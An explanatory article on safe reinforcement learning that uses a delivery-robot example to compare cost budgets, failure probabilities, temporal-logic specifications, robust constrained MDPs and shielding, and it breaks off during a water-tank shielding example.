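# Safe reinforcement learning with and without a model of the system's dynamics

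## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safe, and what is a dynamics model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Ordinarily, the agent may try any action while it learns, and may end up doing anything that brings reward. Safe reinforcement learning limits the harm the agent may do while it learns, after it has learned, or both. The field draws on two older traditions. Control engineers usually start with equations for a machine and prove that it stays within bounds under known operating conditions, while reinforcement-learning researchers usually start with data, so their methods can adapt to settings for which nobody has written equations but come with weaker proofs. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues draw roughly this contrast in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), and report that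 the literature on safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years.

Methods differ in what their designers mean by "safe" and in how much those designers know about how the system responds to actions. These are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse because they tend to be correlated in the literature.

### Markov decision processes

Nearly all work in this field describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$ that assigns a number to each step. For a mobile robot, the state might hold its position, speed and battery charge, and an action might be a command to the wheels. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the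 probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. If earlier history also matters, the designer has to include the relevant part in the state.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Running a policy in an MDP produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that run is the sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

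The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$, averaged over the randomness in the policy and in the transitions. Two policies with the same expected return can have very different worst runs.

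A delivery robot has two routes to the same door. The short route runs beside a ledge, and the robot falls off with probability 0.1. Its expected reward is 10 per delivery, which already accounts for the deliveries that end in a fall. The long route has a reward of 6 and no falls. An agent that only maximises expected return takes the short route every time.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot falls changes its choice only if the penalty is large enough. The size needed depends on the probability 0.1, which the designer may not know. More generally, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that including costs in the reward takes tuning and does not guarantee that the policy respects any limit. This is a reason to state the reward and the limit separately, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017),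 in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, recommend for machines that work around people.

### How much the designer knows about the dynamics

A dynamics model describes which states follow a given state and action, and with what probability or within what bounds. It can be an equation that computes the next state from the current state, the action and some noise, or it can be the transition function $P$ itself; Brunke and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Bounds can be useful even without probabilities. Suppose the designer knows that the robot's wheels never slip sideways by more than three centimetres in one step, but not how often they slip. The designer can't compute an expected reward from this, but can prove that a robot driving parallel to the ledge, ten centimetres from the edge, will not fall on its next step.

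Knowledge of the dynamics comes in four degrees.

- Known: the designer has the transition probabilities, or bounds that really hold, and can work out the consequences of a policy without running it. Value iteration, a classical planning method, needs the probabilities.
- Learned: the agent or the designer estimates a model from data, often on top of partial knowledge. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as a nominal part, which comes from prior knowledge, plus an unknown part to learn. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the unknown part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, and the margins shrink as data come in.
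- Available only as a simulator: a program returns a sampled next state and does not reveal the probabilities behind it. If the user may start it from any state, researchers also call it a generative model. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many imagined futures from the present position, works with this kind of access.
- Absent: the agent acts, sees what happens and has to carry on from there, perhaps with the option of going back to the start. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, assume the strict version, in which the designer does not even know which transitions have a probability above zero.

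Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, order three of these kinds of access to the dynamics. Anyone who has the full probabilities can sample from every state, and anyone who can sample from every state can choose to move only forward, so each kind of access includes the next. Full probabilities are usually the hardest to obtain, while forward interaction is available simply by acting in the real world. A learned model does not fit into this order. It can be queried anywhere, as a known model can, but some of its predictions are wrong. The errors are likely to be largest where data are sparse, and a robot that has sensibly avoided a ledge will have the least data there.

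The terms "model" and "model-free" can be misleading. Moerland and colleagues call anything that can be queried in any order a "model", including a sampler. A narrower definition that excludes samplers is better for questions of safety, because a sampler can show that an outcome happens but can never rule one out. "Model-free" describes an algorithm that learns from experience without building or receiving a model, regardless of the setting in which it is run. For example, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) treat the transition function as unknown, train policies in simulation, and then transfer them directly to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. Their algorithm doesn't use the simulator's equations, although somebody had to write those equations to build the simulator.

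### What "safe" can mean

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and Brunke and colleagues sort constraints into three levels of strength. Most of these constraints give "safe" one of five meanings.

The most popular is a bound on expected cost. The designer adds a cost function $c(s, a)$ alongside the reward, sets a budget $d$, and asks for the policy that solves

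$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

An MDP with such a budget is a constrained MDP. Constrained MDPs are popular partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so methods for one work on the other. However, the budget limits only the average cost. A policy that does one unit of damage on every delivery and a policy that does a hundred units on one delivery in a hundred have the same expected cost.

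A designer who cares more about disasters than wear and tear may prefer to bound the probability of failure, by naming a set of unsafe states and requiring that a run enters any of them with probability at most some tolerance $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the robot is allowed to take the short route every time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 rules this out, but still allows the robot to choose between the two routes by flipping a fair coin.

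Expected cost and probability of failure are closely related. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, without discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. Limiting this expected cost to $\beta$ therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most $\beta$, but it also rules out some policies that meet that bound. For example, a robot that enters a forbidden strip on one run in ten, and stays there for twenty steps, has a failure probability of 0.1 but an expected cost of 2.

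If a failure ends the run, as a fall does, the robot can incur the cost only once, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure. The method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) relies on this, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that a limit on the probability of entering unsafe states becomes an expected-cost limit in the same way. Mestres and colleagues insist that the two formulations are not equivalent, but these claims don't seem to conflict, since they allow general safe sets that a run can leave and re-enter. Discounting makes the two quantities differ even for falls, although Kushwaha and colleagues write that the discounted cost is "essentially" the probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a fall toward the cost limit.

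Other requirements apply at each step, such as a robot arm's maximum torque, a drone's permitted band of altitude, or a speed limit that changes along a car's route. Wachi and colleagues distinguish two versions. The weaker one keeps the expected cost at each step below a threshold, while the much stronger one keeps the cost itself below the threshold at every step with probability 1. If the expected cost is the chance of a fall, the weaker version can allow a large risk to build up over a long run. An independent one per cent chance at each step gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one fall over ten steps and 63 per cent over a hundred.

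Categorical safety is the requirement that failure has probability zero on every run. Wachi and colleagues use the mathematical term "almost surely" for constraints of this kind, and in the scheme of Brunke and colleagues it corresponds to the top level, hard constraints. The expected number of failures can be zero only if the probability of failure is zero, so a budget of zero falls, a failure tolerance of zero and categorical safety are equivalent, and under any of them the robot must take the long route.

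Setting the budget of a constrained MDP to zero defines categorical safety, but experience alone cannot confirm that an agent meets that definition. A route with a fall probability of 0.03 still yields a hundred deliveries without a fall about one time in twenty, and a longer record without falls only lowers the plausible risk without eliminating it. Showing that a fall can never happen requires knowing that certain transitions are impossible, which is knowledge of the dynamics.

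The fifth meaning, satisfaction of a temporal specification, needs some logic.

### "Always", "eventually" and a two-state automaton

A specification is a formal statement of which sequences of events are acceptable. Researchers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify systems. An LTL formula starts from propositions such as "fallen" or "delivered", and a labelling function maps each state of the MDP to the propositions that are true in it. The operator "always", written G, requires something to hold at every step from now on; "eventually", written F, requires it to hold at some step. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control exercises: keeping a pole balanced on a cart is "G up", driving a car to a hilltop is "F goal", and swinging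 a pendulum up and holding it there is "F G up". As the definitions in *DeepLTL* (2024) show, each operator can be defined using the other, since "always safe" means "not eventually unsafe". A third operator, "until", requires one thing to hold up to the moment another becomes true. For the robot, "G not fallen and F delivered" covers both the safety requirement and the job.

Algorithms usually translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of the states as the run unfolds and records the information needed to check the specification. The automaton for "never fall" has two states, "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact" and moves permanently to "broken" the first time the label "fallen" appears. A run satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves "intact". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues,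 2017) uses automata of this type, in which a run is acceptable if it visits only safe states.

The automaton adds little for "never fall", because the robot's state already shows whether it has fallen off the ledge. It is needed when a requirement depends on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. No single snapshot of the valve shows a violation, so the automaton has to count how long the valve has been open. Adding the automaton's state to the state of the MDP makes the relevant history part of the current state, as the Markov assumption requires.

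If a run violates an "always" requirement such as "never fall", it does so at a specific moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. Alshiekh and colleagues call a specification with this property a safety specification. "Eventually deliver" lacks this property, because a robot that has not delivered after a thousand steps might still do so on the next one.

Each run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, but the formula doesn't specify how often runs must satisfy it. Alshiekh and colleagues require every run to satisfy the safety part. Bozkurt and colleagues look for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, though even that policy's probability may be well below 1 in a difficult environment. If the long route always ends in a delivery, it satisfies the robot's formula with probability 1, while the short route does so with probability at most 0.9. The rewards of 10 and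 6 don't affect this comparison unless the designer adds them back in.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A designer can impose any of these requirements on the agent's final policy, on every policy it tries while learning, or on both. Wachi and colleagues list safety during learning and safety of the final policy separately in their table of methods. Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for constrained MDPs are safe only at convergence and may break the limit before then. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as requiring the agent to satisfy the safety specification during both learning and execution.

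The stronger demand is hard to meet for an agent that starts with no knowledge. If the robot has to learn the figure 0.1 by driving the short route, it will more likely than not have fallen at least once by its seventh trip, and a hundred trips mean about ten falls. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration without prior knowledge is ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption about the dynamics. They assume a rough initial model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays within budget under every version of the dynamics that model allows. They then guarantee, with high probability, that each policy the agent tries keeps its expected cost within the limit, though any single run may still exceed it.

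Some designers avoid the difficulty by training the agent outside the real environment. In a simulator a fall does no damage, so the safety of the final policy may be all that matters. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, and Wachi and colleagues note that they are inherently safe during training because the agent doesn't interact with the environment. With both approaches, it remains uncertain how closely the simulator or the recordings match the world in which the robot will drive.

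### What a PAC guarantee promises

A good deal of theory concerns how much experience an agent needs before anyone should trust what it has learned. The standard promise is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Write $V^*$ for the value of the best policy and $V^{\text{learned}}$ for the value of the policy the agent outputs after $N$ sampled transitions, where value may mean expected return or the probability of satisfying a formula. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, the algorithm has a PAC guarantee if, for any $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it can output a policy with

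$$\Pr\big(V^{\text{learned}} \ge V^* - \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

"Approximately" means that the policy may fall short of the best one by up to $\epsilon$. "Probably" means that, with probability at most $\delta$, the samples are so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. The guarantee is useful in practice only if one can fix the number of samples $N$ in advance from $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the problem, without knowing the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues call an algorithm sample-efficient if $N$ grows at most polynomially in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Convergence in the limit is a much weaker guarantee because it provides no stopping point.

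The $\delta$ in a PAC guarantee is a probability over the training data, separate from the robot's chance of falling during a delivery. The guarantee also doesn't restrict what happens while the $N$ samples are collected, so the robot could fall off the ledge several hundred times in that period and still meet the guarantee.

### Two approaches, four combinations

Two combinations of these choices have become distinct approaches. In one, the designer states safety as a cost budget or a set of states the agent must never leave, and uses a known dynamics model to compute a policy or to check actions before the machine moves. In the other, the designer writes safety and the task together as a temporal specification, and the agent learns from interaction without a model. Researchers have also worked out the other two combinations, which use constraints without a model and specifications with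 one.

| | Dynamics known | Dynamics unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a limit on cost | Linear programming for a constrained MDP | Constrained policy optimisation |
| Safety as a temporal specification | Shielding | Q-learning from LTL |

Linear programming, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe for finite constrained MDPs, finds how often the agent should take each action in each state. It needs the transition probabilities because they appear in its equations. Constrained policy optimisation, from Achiam and colleagues, improves a neural-network policy in small steps and estimates reward and cost from sampled runs. Shielding, from Alshiekh and colleagues, identifies in advance which actions could lead to a violation and blocks them. Bozkurt and colleagues translate an LTL formula into an automaton, reward the agent for reaching the automaton's accepting states, and then apply Q-learning,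 a model-free method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state.

The table's categories are less distinct in practice. Shielding and linear programming both count as "known", but shielding requires less knowledge of the dynamics. Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse, finite, conservative description without probabilities, and their agent still learns its task by trial and error behind the shield. The rows also overlap. A control engineer would call "never leave this set of states" a hard constraint, and a logician would write it as the formula "G safe". Kushwaha and colleagues note that a temporal specification can often be included in a constrained MDP by adding the automaton's state to the MDP. For "never fall", that could mean assigning a cost of 1 when the automaton enters "broken", which is the same cost on falls as before. Simulators and learned models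 lie somewhere between the columns, and a single robot can fit both, since its designer may know its braking distance to the centimetre but have no model of the pedestrians.

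## How does constrained optimisation find a safe policy when the dynamics are known?

A constrained MDP can have several cost functions, each with its own budget. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and most later work builds on it. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, and there are few enough states to list, the designer can compute the best policy before the robot moves. The computation uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

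### A linear program over visits

The return isn't linear in the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ with which the policy picks each action, so these probabilities are awkward unknowns to solve for. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for passing through two doors in a row, and the run ends if it turns back at either. The policy that always goes through has a return of 1, and the policy that always turns back has a return of 0. The policy midway between them, which goes through each door with probability 1/2, has a return of 1/4 rather than the 1/2 that linearity would give.

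Counting visits avoids this problem. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives reward $r(s,a)$ and incurs cost $c(s,a)$. The return is therefore $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, both of which are linear in $x$.

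Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, every state has to satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a').$$

The left side counts visits to $s$, and the right side counts starts there plus arrivals from other states. The linear program maximises the return over all $x \ge 0$ that satisfy these flow equations and the budget. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

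If the rewards and costs of each state and action are given, the transition probabilities appear only in the flow equations. If these probabilities are wrong, the program still returns a policy, but the visits it calculates won't match the ones the agent makes. The program also has one unknown for every state-action pair, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that it isn't directly applicable to large problems.

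The delivery robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. The robot chooses a route once per delivery, so discounting can be ignored, and a fall has a cost of 1. With a fall budget of 0.05, the program is

$$\max\; 10\,x_{\text{short}} + 6\,x_{\text{long}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\text{short}} + x_{\text{long}} = 1, \quad x_{\text{fallen}} = 0.1\,x_{\text{short}}, \quad x_{\text{fallen}} \le 0.05.$$

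The 0.1 in the second equation is the transition probability. The last two conditions together limit $x_{\text{short}}$ to 0.5, so the robot should take the short route half the time, which gives a return of 8.

The best policy therefore chooses between the routes at random. Without randomising, the robot can only take the short route every time, which breaks the budget, or the long route every time, which has a return of 6 and leaves the budget unused. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with the general result that some policy with fixed action probabilities is optimal in a finite constrained MDP, and that it may have to randomise. They mention randomising in connection with several constraints, but here one constraint is enough to require it. An agent with a single budget needs to randomise in at most one state, because a linear program that has an optimum has one with no more non-zero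 unknowns than constraints.

With a budget of zero, which amounts to categorical safety, the return drops to 6. Over a thousand deliveries, the budget of 0.05 results in about fifty falls and 2,000 more reward than categorical safety.

### The price of a fall

Those figures work out at 40 units of reward per fall, and the same number comes out of a second way of solving the problem. Write $C(\pi)$ for the expected cost of a policy and $d$ for the budget. The Lagrangian is

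$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost. For any fixed price, maximising over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, which value iteration can solve. The maximum, written $g(\lambda)$, is never lower than the best return within the budget, because a policy within the budget loses nothing from the extra term. The dual problem is to find the price that makes this upper bound as low as possible.

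For the robot, the short route is worth $10 - 0.1\lambda$ and the long route 6, so

$$g(\lambda) = \max(10 - 0.1\lambda,\; 6) + 0.05\lambda.$$

The Lagrangian's maximum over policies falls from 10 when the multiplier is 0 to 8 when it is 40, then rises. The minimum of 8 matches the best return found by the linear program. The multiplier of 40 is also the rate at which the best return increases with the budget, so raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the best return from 8 to 8.4.

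In many non-convex problems, the lowest upper bound is above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that constrained MDPs have no such gap if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), and policies are free to randomise in any way.

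Their proof relies on occupancy measures. The average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. In the example with two doors, that policy tosses a coin at the first door and always goes through the second, for a return of 1/2. This averaging property makes the best return a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition rules out a duality gap. The long route satisfies Slater's condition for a budget of 0.05, but no policy satisfies it for a budget of zero, since costs can't be negative. In a finite MDP, linear programming duality still rules out a gap, and for the robot any Lagrange multiplier of 40 or more gives the right value of 6.

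Knowing the right multiplier isn't always enough to find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore seems too optimistic when it infers from the theorem that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary ones, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. With a multiplier of 40, the two routes are worth the same, so "always short" scores as well as the coin toss, even though it exceeds the budget. Below 40 the robot should always take the short route, and above 40 always the long one, so no fixed multiplier makes mixing the routes better than always taking one of them.

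The same difficulty appears when an algorithm searches for the price. The usual rule, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, is to raise the price in proportion to the overspend and lower it in proportion to the underspend:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 60 and a multiplier that starts at zero, the robot takes the short route and the multiplier rises by 3 each round, reaching 39 after thirteen rounds and 42 after fourteen. From then on, the multiplier alternates between these two values and the robot alternates between the two routes. Averaged over the rounds, this is the right policy, but the policy from any one round uses either twice the budget or none of it. Model-free algorithms based on multipliers have the same problem, whereas the linear program finds the right mixture of routes directly.

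### When the model is wrong

Suppose the true probability of a fall on the short route is 0.2. The robot that chooses its route by tossing a coin then has an expected cost of 0.10, which is twice its budget, and nothing in the calculation showed that the robot would exceed the budget. If the short route's reward is still 10, the robot should have taken that route only one time in four, for an expected return of 7.

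Optimisation makes this kind of failure more likely. Whenever taking more risk increases the reward, the best policy takes as much risk as the constraint allows, so even a slight underestimate of the risk puts it over the limit.

The robot makes only one choice, so the error has no time to grow. In longer tasks a small error in the transition probabilities can put the agent in a state where it should never have been, and everything that follows is then wrong too. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the total effect. Suppose that in every state the model misplaces at most a fraction $\eta$ of the probability of the next state, and that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. The true expected cost of any policy then differs from the computed one by at most

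$$\frac{\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because the model can be wrong at any of those steps, and each error can affect the cost of all later steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) highlights this quadratic growth.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original bound is loose when the horizon is long. Its proof allows the model to misplace a further $\eta$ of the probability at every step without limit, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They tracked the share of probability on which model and reality still agree, which is at least $(1-\eta)^t$ after $t$ steps, and obtained the bound

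$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}.$$

| Discount factor | Misplaced probability per step | Highest possible cost | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

Lobel and Parr's bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because they give an example that reaches it exactly. The example can be recast as a safety problem in which, according to the model, a robot on firm ground stays there for ever, so its computed cost is zero. In reality, the robot has a one per cent chance at each step of slipping into a ditch that it can't leave, at a cost of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true expected cost is 49.7 out of a possible 100.

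A designer can use the lemma to set a safety margin by planning with a smaller budget than the real one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a model that is accurate to within 0.1 per cent at each step, the margin has to be 9. If the real budget is 5, this method can't certify any policy, even one with a computed cost of zero. The lemma assumes the worst about where the errors are, and most models will do better. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve how one trains the model rather than to sharpen the analysis of the bound.

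### Planning for the worst plausible model

Robust constrained MDPs take model error into account from the start. The designer replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible ones and solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} C(\pi, P) \le d.$$

A policy that satisfies this constraint stays within budget as long as the true dynamics are in the set. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for policies trained in a simulator, because they may stay within budget there but exceed it in the real world.

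If the robot's designer knows only that the fall probability is between 0.05 and 0.2, and the short route's reward is 10 whatever the probability, the robust policy takes the short route one time in four and has a return of 7. If the true probability is 0.1, the robot uses only half of its budget and earns 1 less per delivery than it could have. A designer who can't rule out any fall probability has to assume that the short route always causes a fall. The robot then takes that route one time in twenty, for a return of 6.2, so greater uncertainty brings the robust answer closer to the categorical one.

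Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, ran an experiment much like this. Their agent could cross a small grid by a short path near hazards or a longer, safer one. Every move worked as intended in training, but the agent sometimes slipped in the test environment. A standard constrained algorithm learned the short path, while their robust algorithm learned the long one.

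The shape of the set $\mathcal{P}$ affects how pessimistic the answer is. Most researchers use "rectangular" sets, which allow the worst case for each state and action independently. If the robot may face a wet floor or a weak battery, but never both, a rectangular set can still include the case in which it faces both. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, acknowledge that rectangular sets can make policies overly conservative. With general sets, however, even computing the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard. If P differs from NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time on all large problems.

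The duality result also fails when the policy must be robust. Ma and colleagues prove this with an agent that earns 1 for each step it spends at home but must also spend some time away. Its attempts to leave succeed with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.75 for its reward and 0.25 for its time away, so the agent has to plan for two probabilities that can't both be true. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required time away of 0.1, their formulas give a best return of 1.727, while the dual problem gives 1.755.

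The gap arises because mixing policies no longer works as it did with a known model. An agent could achieve 1.755 by tossing a weighted coin once, before the run, to decide whether to always stay or always try to leave. In an ordinary constrained MDP, some policy that randomises at each step would produce the same visits, but here that policy depends on the unknown probability of leaving.

Researchers have responded mainly by avoiding Lagrange multipliers. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues improves a violated constraint if there is one, and the reward otherwise. Its guarantee allows an error in both the return and the constraints that grows with the width of the uncertainty set, so it is weakest where robustness is most needed. Ganguly and colleagues guarantee a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints, provided that the designer knows how much slack the best policy leaves. *Mirror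 Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the Lagrangian and trains the transition probabilities as an opponent to the policy. It reports significant gains in robustness over baseline methods in experiments.

Handling uncertainty takes far more computing than solving the original linear program. One of Ganguly and colleagues' test problems has six states and two actions. Without uncertainty, it would be a linear program with twelve unknowns, which a laptop solves almost instantly. Their robust method took 49 seconds on a desktop processor, and an earlier method took between 191 and 290 seconds, depending on the discount factor. The earlier method also relies on a binary search, which can fail when cost estimates are noisy, as *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out.

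Faster algorithms are unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy meets a set of robust budgets is NP-hard, even with rectangular uncertainty. They also show that several published convergence guarantees, including one from Kitamura's earlier work, are wrong. In their counterexample, with three states and two possible transition functions, the standard descent method gets stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a cost of 0.1.

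These results seem to conflict with the fast convergence that Ganguly and colleagues prove, but the assumptions behind their theorem probably explain the difference. Among other things, the theorem requires a single policy to be best from every starting state for the combined objective of reward and constraints. If both results are correct, the hard problems must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions, and a designer may have no easy way to tell whether a given problem is one of the hard ones.

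### Which harms belong in a budget

Even with a perfect model, an expected-cost budget limits only the average cost across runs. When the coin sends the robot along the ledge, its risk of falling is 0.1, twice the budget, and the safe deliveries don't reduce that risk for anyone standing below. Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter constraint, which requires a run's total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1. A fall costs 1, so under this constraint any budget below 1 rules out the short route.

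A budget $d$ on the average cost partly limits the risk of disasters. If costs are never negative, the probability that a run's total cost is $k$ or more is at most $d/k$. A designer who assigns a cost of 1,000 to a collision with a person and sets a budget of 0.05 therefore limits the probability of a collision to at most 1 in 20,000 per run. However, assigning such a large cost makes the calculation very sensitive to errors in the model. An error of 0.001 in the probability of a collision shifts the expected cost by 1, which is twenty times the budget.

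Limiting the average is right for some harms. Kushwaha and colleagues list resource use among the things a cost function can measure, and an operator who pays for battery wear or minor repairs cares about the total over many runs, which is fairly predictable from the average. Suppose a fall only scratches the casing. An operator making a thousand deliveries with the coin policy can expect about fifty falls, and will rarely see fewer than 36 or more than 64.

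Other harms need a budget because no policy can avoid them completely. In a medical example from Kushwaha and colleagues, the agent chooses treatments subject to a maximum dose and a bound on the probability that the patient dies. If every available treatment carries some risk of death, no policy can reduce that probability to zero. The agent can always stay within the maximum dose, however.

Kushwaha and colleagues make a similar point about robot arms, where exceeding the torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage. If a single breach is unacceptable and the agent can always avoid one, there is little reason to trade breaches against reward, however heavily they are penalised. Designers often enforce such limits with a safety filter, which checks each action before the machine carries it out.

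## How can a known model keep every run safe?

A filter that checks only whether the next state is safe acts too late. Suppose the delivery robot is 1 metre from the ledge and driving straight at it at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so no command can keep it from going over, even though it will be on firm ground for another half-second. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A filter has to keep the agent out of those states too, and finding them takes some knowledge of the dynamics.

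### The states from which the agent can stay safe

A controlled-invariant safe set is a set of safe states in which the agent can always remain by choosing suitable actions. More formally, a set $\Omega$ qualifies if it contains no failure states and every state $s$ in it has at least one action $a$ with

$$\operatorname{supp} P(\cdot \mid s, a) \subseteq \Omega.$$

The support, "supp", is the set of next states that can occur. If two sets qualify, so does their union, because in each state the agent can use the action that worked there before. A largest such set therefore exists, written $\Omega^*$. The robot needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$, so when it is heading for a ledge $x$ metres away, its state is in $\Omega^*$ exactly when $v^2/2 \le x$.

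$\Omega^*$ depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability (the support), so a transition that happens one time in ten has the same effect as one that happens one time in a million. The designer therefore doesn't need the probabilities that a linear program requires. But if the model leaves out even one transition that can occur, the computed set may contain states from which the agent can't stay safe.

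*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that outside $\Omega^*$ every policy with fixed action probabilities has some chance of failing eventually. Inside $\Omega^*$, the paper calls an action safe if all its possible next states are also in $\Omega^*$. A "perfect", or least restrictive, filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. At the junction between the delivery robot's two routes, a perfect filter always blocks the short route.

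*Physical AI* (2026) explains that any filter has a part that judges the proposed action and a part that supplies the replacement. Engineers build the judging part in four main ways, each needing different knowledge of the dynamics.

### Shields: solving a game in advance

If the system has a finite number of states, a designer can find $\Omega^*$ by elimination. The designer starts with every state that is not a failure, deletes each state in which every action could lead to a failure or to a deleted state, and repeats the deletion step until no such states remain.

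Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields by solving a safety game, which amounts to the same procedure. An imaginary opponent picks the agent's next observation from those the abstraction of the system permits, and the agent then picks its action. The agent wins if it never violates the specification. The states from which it can always win form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in that region.

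One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Combining the automaton for these rules with the abstraction of the tank gives a game with 602 states.

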